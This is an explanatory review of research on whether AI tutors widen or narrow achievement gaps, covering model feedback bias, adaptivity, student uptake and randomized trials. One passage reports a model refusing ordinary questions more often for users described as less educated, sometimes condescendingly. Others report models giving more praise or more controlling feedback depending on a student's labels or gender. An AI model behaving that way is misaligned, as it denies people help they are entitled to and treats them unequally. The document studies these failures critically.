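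The models gave more praise and less criticism to students labeled unmotivated or learning-disabled, and to those labeled Black, Hispanic, Asian or female. Students labeled as low achievers got shorter and more disapproving comments. A struggling student could therefore get too little criticism or too little encouragement, depending on how her school had labeled her. Human teachers make similar mistakes. In studies that Tan and colleagues cite, teachers overpraised minority students' work and held back criticism for fear of seeming racist. Teachers also expected less of English learners and students with learning disabilities.

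Simpler help is easiest to defend when it responds to the student's own work and still leads to what her classmates are learning. *Who Benefits, and When?* (2026) describes Rachael, who had changed schools and missed earlier material. She couldn't do third-grade mathematics problems, so her adaptive practice platform recommended first-grade ones, which she kept getting right. She worked up from there until she could solve the third-grade problems and follow her teacher in class. This is one student's account, so it doesn't establish that the software made the difference. But the platform used her answers to make the work easier, and then to make it harder as she improved. A label such as "Does not meet academic standards" stays in a prompt until someone deletes it, and it would affect the comments on even a student's best essay.

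### Newer models

The four models in *Marked Pedagogies* date from 2023 and 2024. Tan and colleagues don't expect larger models to solve the problem, because biased word associations have persisted across model generations.

The closest follow-up, *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026), varied gender instead of proficiency. It collected feedback from six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 student essays. When gendered words in the essays were swapped, such as "he" for "she," all six models' feedback changed more from male to female than from female to male. When the prompt stated the author's gender instead, only the GPT and Llama models' feedback changed. Feedback was more controlling with female cues and left more decisions to the student with male cues, which resembles the use of "should" for weak students and "consider" for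 strong ones.

A newer model may still react to a label describing the student, though some models don't. Gender is easier to test than proficiency because feedback on the same essay shouldn't change with gender at all, while nobody can say in advance how much it should change for a weak writer. How models released in 2026 respond to the label "does not meet academic standards" is an open question, but it would be easy to test because the essays Tan and colleagues used are public.

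### Whether AI tutors adapt enough

A tutor that gave every student the same help would do well on these tests but still be a poor tutor. Adaptive practice software changes its response after a mistake because programmers wrote rules for it. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) tested whether language models adapt without such rules. They took 75 moments from sessions in which children solved equations in Lynnette, a practice program, with a parent's help, and had models suggest what the parent could say next. The prompt included the child's correct and incorrect steps, the skills involved, any hints on display and the program's suggested next step. Borchers and Shou then removed one of these at a time. If a model was using the child's mistakes, its suggestions should change when the mistakes were removed.

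Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o wrote 1,350 responses. Only one of the 15 comparisons was significant, for Llama 3 70B when the wrong steps were missing. With 15 comparisons, there is about an even chance of at least one significant result by luck alone.

However, the test was hard to pass. Borchers and Shou measured how much responses to the same moment differed with and without the information, and compared this with the difference between randomly shuffled pairs of responses, most of which came from different moments. A model therefore passed only if deleting the mistakes changed its responses more than moving to a different moment usually would. The models may have adapted in ways too small for the test to detect. Borchers and Shou conclude that tutors built on such models are unlikely to produce the learning gains of older tutoring software, but they measured differences in wording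 and did not measure learning.

More recent models do respond to information about a student, though not always to the right information. Hatchett, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context Matters*, gave GPT-5.2 profiles of 50 invented calculus students, based on a standard questionnaire about motivation and study habits. The model had to choose the five most important of 22 teaching strategies, such as worked examples or goal setting, and it made the choice 100 times for each student. Hatchett and colleagues compared how often it chose each strategy with the choices of two calculus instructors, using this measure:

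deviation = ½ × the sum, over all strategies, of |model's share − instructors' share|

The deviation is 0 if the shares match exactly and 1 if the model and the instructors have no strategy in common. Adding the profile reduced the deviation for all 50 students, and by at least a tenth for more than half of them, but the model's plans remained much less tailored to the student than the instructors'.

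To see which details GPT-5.2 was using, Hatchett and colleagues wrote a student profile with 23 traits and removed one at a time. Eight of the traits, such as having two siblings, had nothing to do with learning calculus. How much a trait changed the model's plan was almost unrelated to how important the instructors thought it was (a correlation of 0.11). An interest in crossword puzzles had a noticeable effect, while the student's critical thinking habits had very little.

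The instructors are an uncertain standard because on average they agreed on only about two strategies out of five. They also chose strategies for one trait at a time, which probably made their combined plans look more tailored than a plan for a whole student would be. None of these traits is proficiency, since a student who is anxious about exams can still be excellent at calculus.

A tutor that had worked with a student for months would have a long record of her answers instead of a neat profile. In *RegulaTutor*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how models use such records with LongTutor, a set of 1,000 cases that each include 199 entries from a student's history. The models had to answer factual questions about the record, choose the right diagnosis of the student's difficulty from four options, and teach. Language models graded the teaching from 1 to 5, and one grader, DeepSeek V4.1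 Flash, was also one of the models tested. Li and colleagues then repeated the test with their own software, also called RegulaTutor, which finds relevant entries in the record and turns them into teaching instructions for the model.

| Model | Facts from the record | Diagnosis | Teaching | Diagnosis with RegulaTutor | Teaching with RegulaTutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.5% | 48.2% | 3.11 | 49.1% | 3.33 |
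| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.4% | 45.5% | 3.41 | 37.6% | 3.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 37.7% | 3.56 | 41.0% | 3.26 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.2% | 25.8% | 3.05 | 33.5% | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.4% | 29.3% | 3.03 | 42.2% | 3.67 |

On their own, these 2026 models diagnosed fewer than half of the cases correctly, and Kimi K3 did about as well as guessing. Adaptive practice software avoids much of this difficulty by keeping a running estimate of each skill, so it never has to work through 199 old entries. However, people first have to link every exercise to a skill.

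Better teaching scores did not always come with better diagnoses. With RegulaTutor, graders rated Gemini 3.7 Flash's teaching higher but its diagnoses got worse, while GPT-5.6 Sol's teaching scores fell and its diagnoses improved. A tutor can therefore give a clear, friendly and well-organized lesson on the wrong problem. Struggling students are the least likely to notice, and a school that evaluates a tutor by reading its conversations could easily miss it too.

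RegulaTutor also limits what the model may conclude about a student. After two wrong answers on the same concept, the software explains that concept step by step, but it does not treat the errors as evidence that the student is generally weak or unmotivated. Li and colleagues add that a tutor should be able to revise its view of a student once she has overcome a difficulty. A label from a school record is not limited to one concept or revised as the student improves.

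Few AI tutors use an estimate of what a student knows to decide what to do next. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of conversational AI tutors, most of them published since 2022. Only 20 of the tutors or methods explicitly estimated what the student knew, and 14 used the estimate to choose the tutor's next action. Ten studies measured whether people learned. The review also cites an experiment by Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, in which models instructed to tutor in Spanish at a set level drifted away from it as the conversation went on. A beginner could understand the tutor at first and later be unable to follow it.

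### Students who write less fluently

Most students don't describe themselves to a chatbot, but their writing gives the model some idea of their education and their English. The best-known early study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), used explicit descriptions instead, putting a short biography of the user before 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered the misconception questions less accurately for users with little education or limited English than with no biography. On the science questions, GPT-4's drop was too small to be significant.

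Claude also refused to answer about 11% of the time when the biography described a foreign user with little education, compared with 3.6% without a biography. In one refusal, it wrote that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village." Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. They acknowledge that their invented biographies were close to caricature, which may have exaggerated the results. All three models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to what students would experience today.

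In the more recent *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied the writing itself and left out the biographies. They took real requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate each into several English versions. They controlled the quality of the content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation), each on a four-level scale. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models, and another model graded the replies out of 5.

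The replies rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes from the request, but they tended to be less well organized when the request was, and to use plainer vocabulary when the request did. Replies generally scored higher when the request was in better English. Each one-level improvement in a single quality of the English added 0.04 to 0.14 points, so going from the lowest level to the highest added 0.12 to 0.42. A model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. Poor English could therefore lower the scores of the replies a student gets as much as using a much smaller model would.

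Some of this gap isn't unfair, because a request with a low score for content is vague or underdeveloped, and any tutor would give a worse reply to it. The effect of mechanics is better evidence of a real penalty, because a misspelled request usually asks for the same thing as a correctly spelled one, and mechanics was among the qualities with the largest effects. The measurements are rough. The grading model's scores correlated at only 0.55 with human graders' scores, and a request that a model has deliberately worsened may not resemble one a struggling student would write. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test explanations of schoolwork or the leading commercial models.

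Models can also fail to adapt to a student's English when they should. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment with people who mix Korean or Chinese with English. Two models, EXAONE and Qwen, hardly changed the language of their replies whether the user's proficiency in the second language was limited, adequate for work or native. A student who had just moved to an English-speaking country would get about as much English in the replies as a classmate who had grown up there.

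A good human tutor would ask a student to clarify a confused question. Zhou and colleagues graded only the first reply, so they can't say how often students recover by asking again. They point out that the extra effort is itself a disadvantage, and a student who can't explain what she doesn't understand will find the second question as hard to write as the first.

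## Whether struggling students use the tools, and how

Pessimists expect struggling students to use AI tools less than strong students do, and less effectively, for example by copying an answer that a strong student would question. A school can increase use by setting aside class time, but a student could still spend all of that time copying.

Low use of AI tutors widens the achievement gap only if struggling students use them less than other students do. If nobody uses them, the school has wasted its money, but the gap stays the same.

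### The five percent problem

Developers of adaptive practice software often publish impressive results for "students who used the program as recommended." Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) describes how few students do. In a study of 99 districts by Khan Academy's own researchers, students who practiced for at least 30 minutes a week gained 0.26 SD, but only 4.7% of students practiced that much. Studies of three similar programs, DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL, reported gains of 0.14 to 0.22 SD, and Holt writes that similarly few students used them as recommended.

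The 4.7% may have been unusually motivated students who would have gained from any practice, including practice on paper. Eames and colleagues (2026) better estimated the effect of the practice itself by using chance differences between classrooms in how much students used Khan Academy. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites their result as 0.0047 SD for each hour of practice in a year. Thirty minutes a week over a 36-week school year is 18 hours, which at that rate adds about 0.08 SD, about a third of the 0.26 SD gain that Khan Academy's researchers reported. The comparison is rough, because 30 minutes was a minimum and some students did more, but it suggests that much of the reported gain was due to the kind of student who practices a lot rather than to the practice.

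The evidence that stronger students use the tools more is much weaker than the evidence that use is low. A 2022 study of Zearn, another mathematics program, in Washington, DC, found that the heaviest users were more likely to be white or Asian, more likely to live in high-income areas, and less likely to be at risk of failing. But the Khan Academy study found no particular pattern across student groups.

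Students may also have less choice over how much they use these tools than the word "use" implies. A Harvard study of DreamBox attributed differences in use more to teachers and schools than to students' preferences. Bogdan Yamkovenko, who heads effectiveness research at Khan Academy, makes the same point in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*. Khan Academy has an interest in this conclusion as a developer, but the Harvard study supports it.

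Unequal use is clearer when students have to seek out the help themselves. *The inequity of opt-in educational resources* (Robinson, Bisht and Loeb, 2022) studied a school system that offered students free, on-demand online sessions with human tutors. Only 19% of students ever logged on. According to The Hechinger Report's *Many schools are buying on-demand tutoring*, the share was 12% among students who had failed a class with a D or an F, and students at no risk of failing were twice as likely to log on. Messages to students alone had no effect. Messages to both students and their parents raised use by 46%, but more than 70% of students still never tried the service.

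The weaker students who stayed away may also have had the most to gain from logging on. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) estimates that this kind of human tutoring helps students more when they have mastered less of the material beforehand.

### An AI reading tutor in two districts

Carly Robinson, who led that study, has since tested an AI tutor that schools gave children time to use. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) covers two American districts where more than 80% of the participating children were economically disadvantaged. The plan was for 174 children in grades 1 to 5 to use the tutor in an after-school program in one district, and for 181 children in grades 1 to 3 to use it during the school day in the other. Each child was meant to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week, and the developer said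 that children usually begin to benefit at 30 minutes a week.

The study gave all the children the AI tutor and randomly assigned them to work alone or in groups of two to five with a human helper. The helpers were after-school staff in the first district and middle-school students in the second. They talked with the children for about ten minutes, kept them working on the tutor for 15 minutes, and ended with a few minutes of reflection, but they did not teach reading. Children working alone were supposed to spend the full 30 minutes on the tutor, so the helpers had to raise interest enough to make up for the lost time.

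| | After-school district | In-school district |
|---|---|---|
| Children working alone who ever used the tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Average minutes a week, alone | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes a week with a helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Stories read a week, alone | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Extra stories a week with a helper | 0.20 | 0.92 |

Over the whole program, the children working alone averaged about 50 minutes on the tutor in the first district and about two hours in the second. In weeks when they logged on, they stayed for a reasonable time, about 13 minutes in the first district and 26 in the second, but they used the tutor in only four or five weeks of a program that lasted between 14 and 31 weeks. Helpers got children to do more but didn't make them more likely to log on in the first place. Reading scores were slightly lower with a helper, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

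Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* that the children "never really got close enough to the dosage needed" to show whether AI tutoring works. More use would not have answered that question, because the trial had no group without the tutor and so could measure only what the helpers added.

The trial gives some evidence of unequal use. Among the children working alone, those who used the tutor were more likely to be high achievers and less likely to receive special education. The plan was for everyone to take part, but Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have excused some children. Teachers may also have given children other work that was just as useful.

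Use was so low that even a large difference between children would barely have changed the achievement gap. If the stronger children in the second district had practiced for two hours and the weaker ones not at all, the gap would have grown by about 0.01 SD at the rate Eames and colleagues found for Khan Academy. That rate is for mathematics, so it is only a guide. The inequality would matter more if schools raised use to 30 minutes a week but the same children still stayed away.

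### Eighteen middle schools in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low made it much harder for students to avoid the AI tutor. In 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, students below grade level already attended remedial mathematics sessions scheduled daily for 25 to 40 minutes. For two school years, from 2024 to 2026, some grades in each school were randomly assigned to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual teacher-led practice and, in most schools, used other software without an AI tutor. Khanmigo asked guiding questions instead of giving answers, and students could open it with one click.

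Students in the chosen grades practiced for about 30 minutes a week on average, and for 45 minutes in the second year if they were still in the remedial program. They practiced many times as much as the children in the reading trial. Scheduled time largely solved the problem of getting students to practice, but it did not get them to talk to the tutor.

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low could match every message to the exercise the student was doing. Of 563 students, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the typical student messaged it on only a third of the days she practiced, and in 17% of the exercise sessions where she made a mistake. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but the share of sessions with a message did not detectably change.

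Students in the chosen grades gained 0.06 SD more over a school year than the others, and about 0.08 SD more in the second year. The estimated additional gain for a student who took part for the whole second year is 0.14 SD. Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gains mainly to the practice, because the gains are about the same size as those Eames and colleagues found for Khan Academy without AI. Among students who had the program, those who mastered more skills gained more. Those who chatted more with Khanmigo also gained slightly more, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for skills mastered.

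The trial cannot show whether weaker students talk to the tutor less than strong ones, because every student in it was behind. Oreopoulos and Low also don't break down Khanmigo use by baseline score within that group. They do estimate that the program's effect on achievement was 0.013 SD larger for each additional standard deviation of baseline score, with a margin of error of about 0.08 SD. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether the program widened or narrowed the gap between weak and very weak students.

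Khan has called Khanmigo a "non-event" for most students, not only struggling ones. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way."

### When weaker students use the tools more

A homework tool can attract weaker students more than stronger ones. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, built an AI tutor for a university course in discrete mathematics, where students learn to write proofs. They randomly assigned 148 students to get access after either the first or the second midterm exam. Once everyone had access, students with lower scores on the second midterm and less confidence in their ability used it more. Some students gave reasons in interviews. One felt "less hopeless" about starting a problem, and another liked that the tutor never got impatient.

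An earlier study by Margulieux and colleagues of students learning to program also found more AI use among those with lower grades, less confidence and more fear of failure. Weaker students thus seem to do less optional practice than stronger students, but to ask for help with assignments at least as often. Asking for more help than stronger students would narrow the achievement gap if they learned from it.

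Schools can also change how much students at every level use a program. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, raised Khan Academy use in Indian schools from 7 to 47 minutes a week through supervision, and students at all levels of achievement gained. Uptake was also high in a trial of an AI tutor in Sierra Leone, where teachers led the sessions. So struggling students' low use in the American trials is not fixed.

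### Knowing what to ask

To use a tutor well, a student has to notice that she doesn't understand something, ask a question about the specific difficulty, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Psychologists call this awareness and control of one's own thinking "metacognition."

A student who writes 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 may not see anything to ask about. If the software marks her answer wrong, she knows she made a mistake but not where, so the natural question is "What's the answer?" She would learn more by asking why she can't add the denominators, but she would first have to suspect that step. She also lacks the knowledge to judge the reply, which is part of what Dang and Nguyen call the judgement burden.

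Adaptive practice software often leaves struggling students with nobody to ask. Holt describes a seventh-grader whose task was to "isolate the variable" in an equation. She clicked each answer in turn, and when a researcher asked whether she knew what the question meant, she said "not really." Her program gave her no way to look up the word "isolate." Another program counted its explanatory videos as hints and deducted points for using them, so few students watched them.

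An AI tutor removes that obstacle, and some of the Tennessee students took advantage of this. One asked what "perpendicular" meant, and Khanmigo explained it. But only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Another 39.4% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24.2% were clicks on suggested prompts such as a request to check an answer, and 12.6% were messages such as "idk" or requests for the solution. The remaining 9.3% were unrelated to mathematics, such as requests for jokes, raps and an essay on the history of pizza.

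The bare answers are hard to interpret. A student who types "48" may be making no effort, or she may be responding as intended to a tutor that teaches by asking questions. When students did start a conversation after a mistake, half sent at least three messages, so they did not all give up at once. It is also unclear how often students stayed silent because they didn't know what to ask. Khan Academy's leaders have said that students often struggled to put their questions into words, while Oreopoulos and Low place more weight on effort and habit. After all, students could use the suggested prompts without writing anything, and they still used the tutor after few of their mistakes.

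One student in the proof course described a different limit. They used the tutor when they already had some idea of what to do, and went to a teaching assistant when they did not know how to start a problem. If that is common, a tutor that waits for questions will give the least help to students who are completely lost.

### From 21 programmers to 318 students

Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) first drew attention to this divide in *The Widening Gap*, a small study of 21 beginners at an American university. The students wrote a short program that decides whether a list has more positive or more negative numbers. They could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Prather and colleagues tracked their eye movements and asked them to think aloud.

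Twenty of the 21 students finished within the 35-minute limit, so a teacher who saw only their programs would not have noticed how differently they had used the AI. Some already knew what they wanted to write, used the AI to write it faster and ignored bad suggestions. The suggestions interrupted or misled others, who often finished thinking they had done better than they had. Students with lower grades had more of these difficulties (the correlation between grades and difficulties was −0.50). Their instructor had used Copilot in front of them since the first day of class and had often discussed its mistakes, but this had not been enough to prevent the difficulties.

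Twenty-one volunteers from one course are too few to show how common the divide is. The study also had no group working without AI, but Prather and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study of 31 students who worked on the same problem without it. Most of the difficulties they saw had already appeared in that study. The AI added new ones, but nobody measured whether the struggling students learned less than they would have without it.

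In July 2026, a much larger experiment tested the same idea with a control group. For *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) recruited 318 university students to learn a subject they had not studied before, either game theory or the programming language Python. After a short quiz on the mathematics or programming they would need, the students studied for 40 minutes, did an assignment, reviewed the material and took an exam. Two-thirds of them, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4o until the exam, which everyone took without it.

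Yi and colleagues read the chat records from the assignment and sorted the students who had GPT by their main way of using it:

| Behavior | What the student mainly did | Game theory students | Python students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Did the assignment without GPT | 33 | 5 |
| Rote adoption | Took its answers with little thought | 47 | 28 |
| Active trial | Tried the problem before asking | 47 | 16 |
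| Verification | Questioned or checked its answers | 7 | 5 |
| Error correction | Found and fixed its mistakes | 24 | 0 |

Students who mainly avoided GPT or copied from it did about as well on the exam as students without access to it, and those who mainly used it in other ways did better. In the Python course, GPT made almost no errors on the assignment, so no students corrected any.

Students who knew more at the start were more likely to try, check or correct. Yi and colleagues divided quiz scores into three levels, and in game theory each higher level was associated with a 16-percentage-point higher chance of one of these active behaviors. The association was similar in Python. Students from higher-ranked universities also tended to be more active, though in Python the overall trend with rank could have been due to chance.

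Yi and colleagues compared exam scores among the students with GPT to see how much the behavior mattered. In Python, each step up in prior knowledge was associated with 2.75 more marks. Among equally active students, the difference was 1.88 marks, so behavior accounted for about 32% of the original difference. In game theory, the difference fell from 1.21 to 0.98 marks, or 19%. Behavior accounted for 31% of the difference associated with university rank in Python and 14% in game theory. Better-prepared students therefore kept most of their advantage over others who used GPT in the same broad way.

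These percentages describe differences in exam scores, not in how much students gained from GPT. Better-prepared students would have scored higher even without it. Measuring the gain requires a comparison with the control group, and the evidence from that comparison is much weaker. With each step up in prior knowledge, the estimated gain from GPT rose by 1.05 marks in Python and 0.03 in game theory. Neither increase was distinguishable from zero, and the Python control group had only 27 students. The experiment therefore supports Prather and colleagues' account of how weaker students use AI, but it doesn't establish that AI widened the gap.

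The way Yi and colleagues paid the students may have encouraged copying. The top 30% earned a bonus based on a combined score. The assignment counted for 40% of that score, with extra credit for speed, so students could do well on that part by quickly pasting in answers. Graded homework creates a similar incentive, so the result may still reflect what happens outside the laboratory. Students who abstained or copied in the Python course also became more willing to use AI in their studies afterward, even though it had done little for their exam results.

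### Acting on feedback

A student can ask a good question and still be unable to use the reply. In the Berkeley programming course, Niousha and colleagues found that students acted on more of the comments from the newer of two AI tutors. Students correctly applied between 26% and 60% of the sentences they acted on from the older tutor, depending on the assignment, and between 52% and 56% of those from the newer one.

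Even with the better tutor, students followed more than four-fifths of the advice but got only about half of those changes right on the next attempt. The newer tutor had a clear advantage on the first two assignments but none on the later, harder ones. Students could resubmit as often as they liked, so they could still correct a failed change.

Students were more successful at applying comments that gave the answer away. With the newer tutor, they correctly applied 79% of those comments and 53% of the others. Niousha and colleagues think this is probably because students copied the answers. A developer who tried to maximize the share of advice that students apply correctly would therefore end up with a tutor that does students' work for them.

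These results combine students of all levels, so they cannot show whether struggling students act on less of the advice or have more trouble applying it. They do, however, cover students having difficulty with a particular problem, because the tutor commented only when a program had failed a test.

### Do bad habits cause low scores?

Students may ask chatbots for answers because they are struggling, just as students who find writing hard may be the ones who draft with AI. If so, the link between copying and low scores would be weak evidence of how copying affects scores.

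The AI tutor in the proof course had two parts. One was a chatbot that asked guiding questions but gave the answer if a student insisted. The other reviewed finished proofs and highlighted faulty passages, without conversation. Students who used the chatbot more did worse on the third midterm. When Chen and colleagues accounted for confidence, homework and earlier exam scores, the association shrank by almost half but did not disappear. The remaining association could reflect harm from the chatbot or something those measures did not capture, such as a student falling behind that month. Chen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether chatbot use was a cause or a consequence of low confidence.

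By the final exam, the association with the chatbot had disappeared. Less confident students were now using the proof reviewer more, and those who used it more did better. The same objection applies here, since students who finish a proof early enough to have it reviewed may be better organized. The most reliable results come from the period when access to the tutor was randomly assigned. Students with access scored about 3 points higher on homework, but their exam scores were no different.

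The same caution applies to the 318 students. Access to GPT was randomly assigned, but copying from it was not, and Yi and colleagues describe their analysis of behavior as observational. Students who are tired, bored or weak in mathematics might copy more and score lower, whatever effect copying has.

If struggling students copy a chatbot's answers because they don't know enough mathematics to do anything else, teaching them to question those answers will help little until someone has taught them the mathematics. This objection weakens the case for that training more than it weakens the pessimists' prediction that achievement gaps will widen, because a tutor that struggling students can use only for copying will still help them less than it helps classmates who can question its answers.

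To separate cause from consequence, researchers have to randomize how students use the tutor as well as whether they have it. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment in a single class in the same Tennessee district that randomized both who had an AI tutor and whether students had to use it after a mistake. The AI's help made students more likely to get the next question right. Its effect on a short test a week later was positive but too small and imprecise to rule out chance.

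## Which students gain in controlled trials

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) pooled 14 randomized experiments in which students used AI while learning and then took a test without it. The average gain was 0.19 SD, with a likely range of 0.08 to 0.29, which is about what students gain from human tutors without professional training. Trials that compare weaker and stronger students have had conflicting results on which of them gain.

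### Half the mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone

The best evidence of a widening gap comes from a trial by Google, which would have preferred the opposite result. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which Google ran with Fab AI, an organization that works on educational technology for the children who learn least. The trial enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classes, in grades 7 and 8 of 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The other classes kept their ordinary lessons. Teachers in both groups had attended the same day of training.

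In a Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, and students then worked in pairs at one tablet or computer. One student typed while the other took notes. They used Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which mostly responds with questions instead of solutions. The class then discussed what it had learned. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

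The Gemini classes finished 0.258 SD ahead, with a likely range of 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google then estimated the interaction effect of the baseline score:

benefit = 0.250 + 0.195 × baseline score

A student 1 SD above the average therefore gained 0.445 SD, and a student 1 SD below it gained 0.055 SD. In eight weeks, the gap between them grew by 0.39 SD more than it would have with ordinary lessons. When two students from the same school and grade started 1 SD apart, the stronger one finished about 0.38 SD ahead in the Gemini classes, twice the lead of about 0.19 SD in the comparison classes.

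The likely range for the 0.195 is 0.07 to 0.32, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The weaker student's gain of 0.055 SD is much less certain, and she may have gained nothing, because the margin of error on the average effect alone is about 0.22 SD. The formula also implies that students more than 1.3 SD below the average would have learned more in ordinary lessons, but a straight line is a poor guide to the extremes.

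Some of the widening may come from students' grade rather than their proficiency. Grade 8 classes gained about 0.35 SD from Gemini, while grade 7 classes lost 0.08 SD. Both grades took the same test, and the older students presumably started with higher scores because they had studied mathematics for another year. The equation above allows the benefit to vary by score but not by grade, so part of the extra gain for high scorers could be a gain for all grade 8 students. It is unclear why the grade 7 classes would lose, and there were only 16 of them.

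The usual explanations for a wider gap do not fit this trial well. Whole classes used the tool, for about 15 hours on average, so weaker students could not simply avoid it. Few students were looking for answers. Google used another Gemini model to sort the conversations, and the share of messages aimed at getting a solution fell from 25% in the first week to 1% in late November. Only 2% of Gemini's own messages gave a solution directly. Poor English does not seem to have been the obstacle either, because students at the lowest reading level gained about as much as the rest. Google still suspects that reading, digital skills and motivation held weaker students back.

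Another possibility is that when two students shared a screen, the stronger one did most of the thinking, even though they swapped roles each lesson. Google could not check this because students shared devices and it could not match their conversations to their scores.

There is reason to be a little wary of an average gain that a developer reports for its own product, even when an outside company does the testing. The wider gap is more believable because Google had no incentive to report it.

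### Losses at the University of Maryland

The University of Maryland built an AI assistant for its courses, and its provost wanted evidence before offering it to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In fall 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their classes, which ranged from English to biology. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) followed the instructors' 2,379 students in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*.

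Students in sections with the assistant finished with grades 0.37 SD lower than students in sections of the same course without it, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Their activity on the course website was 0.90 SD lower, a very large drop. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant displaced existing learning activities without making up for them. The estimated losses were larger among first-generation students, whose parents did not finish college.

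This is the most worrying result in these trials, because it shows harm on average and greater harm to a disadvantaged group. But being a first-generation student is only a rough proxy for low proficiency, and these students' larger losses might reflect less help from home when a course goes badly, whatever their proficiency.

The trial is also less precise than its number of students suggests. It randomly assigned the assistant to some of 30 instructors, and each instructor's students shared the same teaching and, presumably, the same grading standard. A few strict graders in one group could noticeably shift the result. The fall in website activity is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on grading.

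### Weak readers who seemed to catch up

The study that people are most likely to cite for a narrowing gap is about reading. Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, recruited Americans aged 18 to 22 online and analyzed the results of 195. Each person read five passages from practice tests for the ACT, a college admissions exam, and answered ten multiple-choice questions on each without the full passage to look back at. They read one passage without help. For the other four, they had a different tool each time, all built on GPT-4:

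- a summary that replaced the passage
- an outline with sections that readers could open and close
- a chatbot that answered their questions
- a "Socratic" chatbot that asked them questions

Etkin and colleagues divided people into two groups by their score on the passage they read without help. The lower group averaged 45% on that passage and 55% to 63% with AI tools. The higher group averaged 82.5% on that passage and 66.5% to 76% with the tools. They concluded that AI helps weak readers and harms strong ones.

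Much of this is probably regression to the mean. The researchers used the same ten-question score to sort people and to measure their improvement, so recovery from one bad passage counts as an effect of the tools. The problem is clearest with the question-answering chatbot. Across all 195 people, the average score was 68.8% without help and 68.2% with this chatbot, yet the lower group appeared to gain 11 points from it and the higher group to lose 7. A fifth passage read without help would probably have produced a similar pattern.

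Etkin and colleagues also grouped people by their SAT or ACT scores, which most had earned one to five years earlier. This is a much fairer test, because bad luck with a passage during the study cannot put anyone in the lower group. Most of the effects disappeared, but the Socratic chatbot still raised the lower group's scores from 66.2% to 71.7%. The higher group's scores fell with it from 76.5% to 72.1%, though that fall could have been due to chance. The Socratic chatbot may have been the only one that helped because readers had to take part in its conversation but could ignore the other chatbot.

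The summaries also narrowed the gap between strong and weaker readers, from about 10 points to 6, but only because strong readers' comprehension fell more. Both groups understood less with a summary than with the full passage.

An experiment with 334 university students in Berlin gives some further evidence that AI tutoring can narrow achievement gaps. The students studied two excerpts from a microeconomics textbook for 25 minutes. Some had a tutor based on GPT-4 throughout, some could use it only after ten minutes of reading, and the rest had only the textbook. In an exam without the tutor, students who had it throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the textbook. The 0.13 SD gain for students who had to wait could have been due to chance. According to *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a post on a research blog, the gains went mainly to students who knew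 less economics at the start and to those less prone to procrastination and distraction.

That is more encouraging for students who are new to a subject but work steadily than for those who are behind because they find it hard to work steadily. Many struggling students have both difficulties.

### Even gains, or too few students to tell

Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it, and randomly assigned which students could use AI. On a short test immediately afterward, taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 SD) higher than the others. Most of the gain remained on another test a week later.

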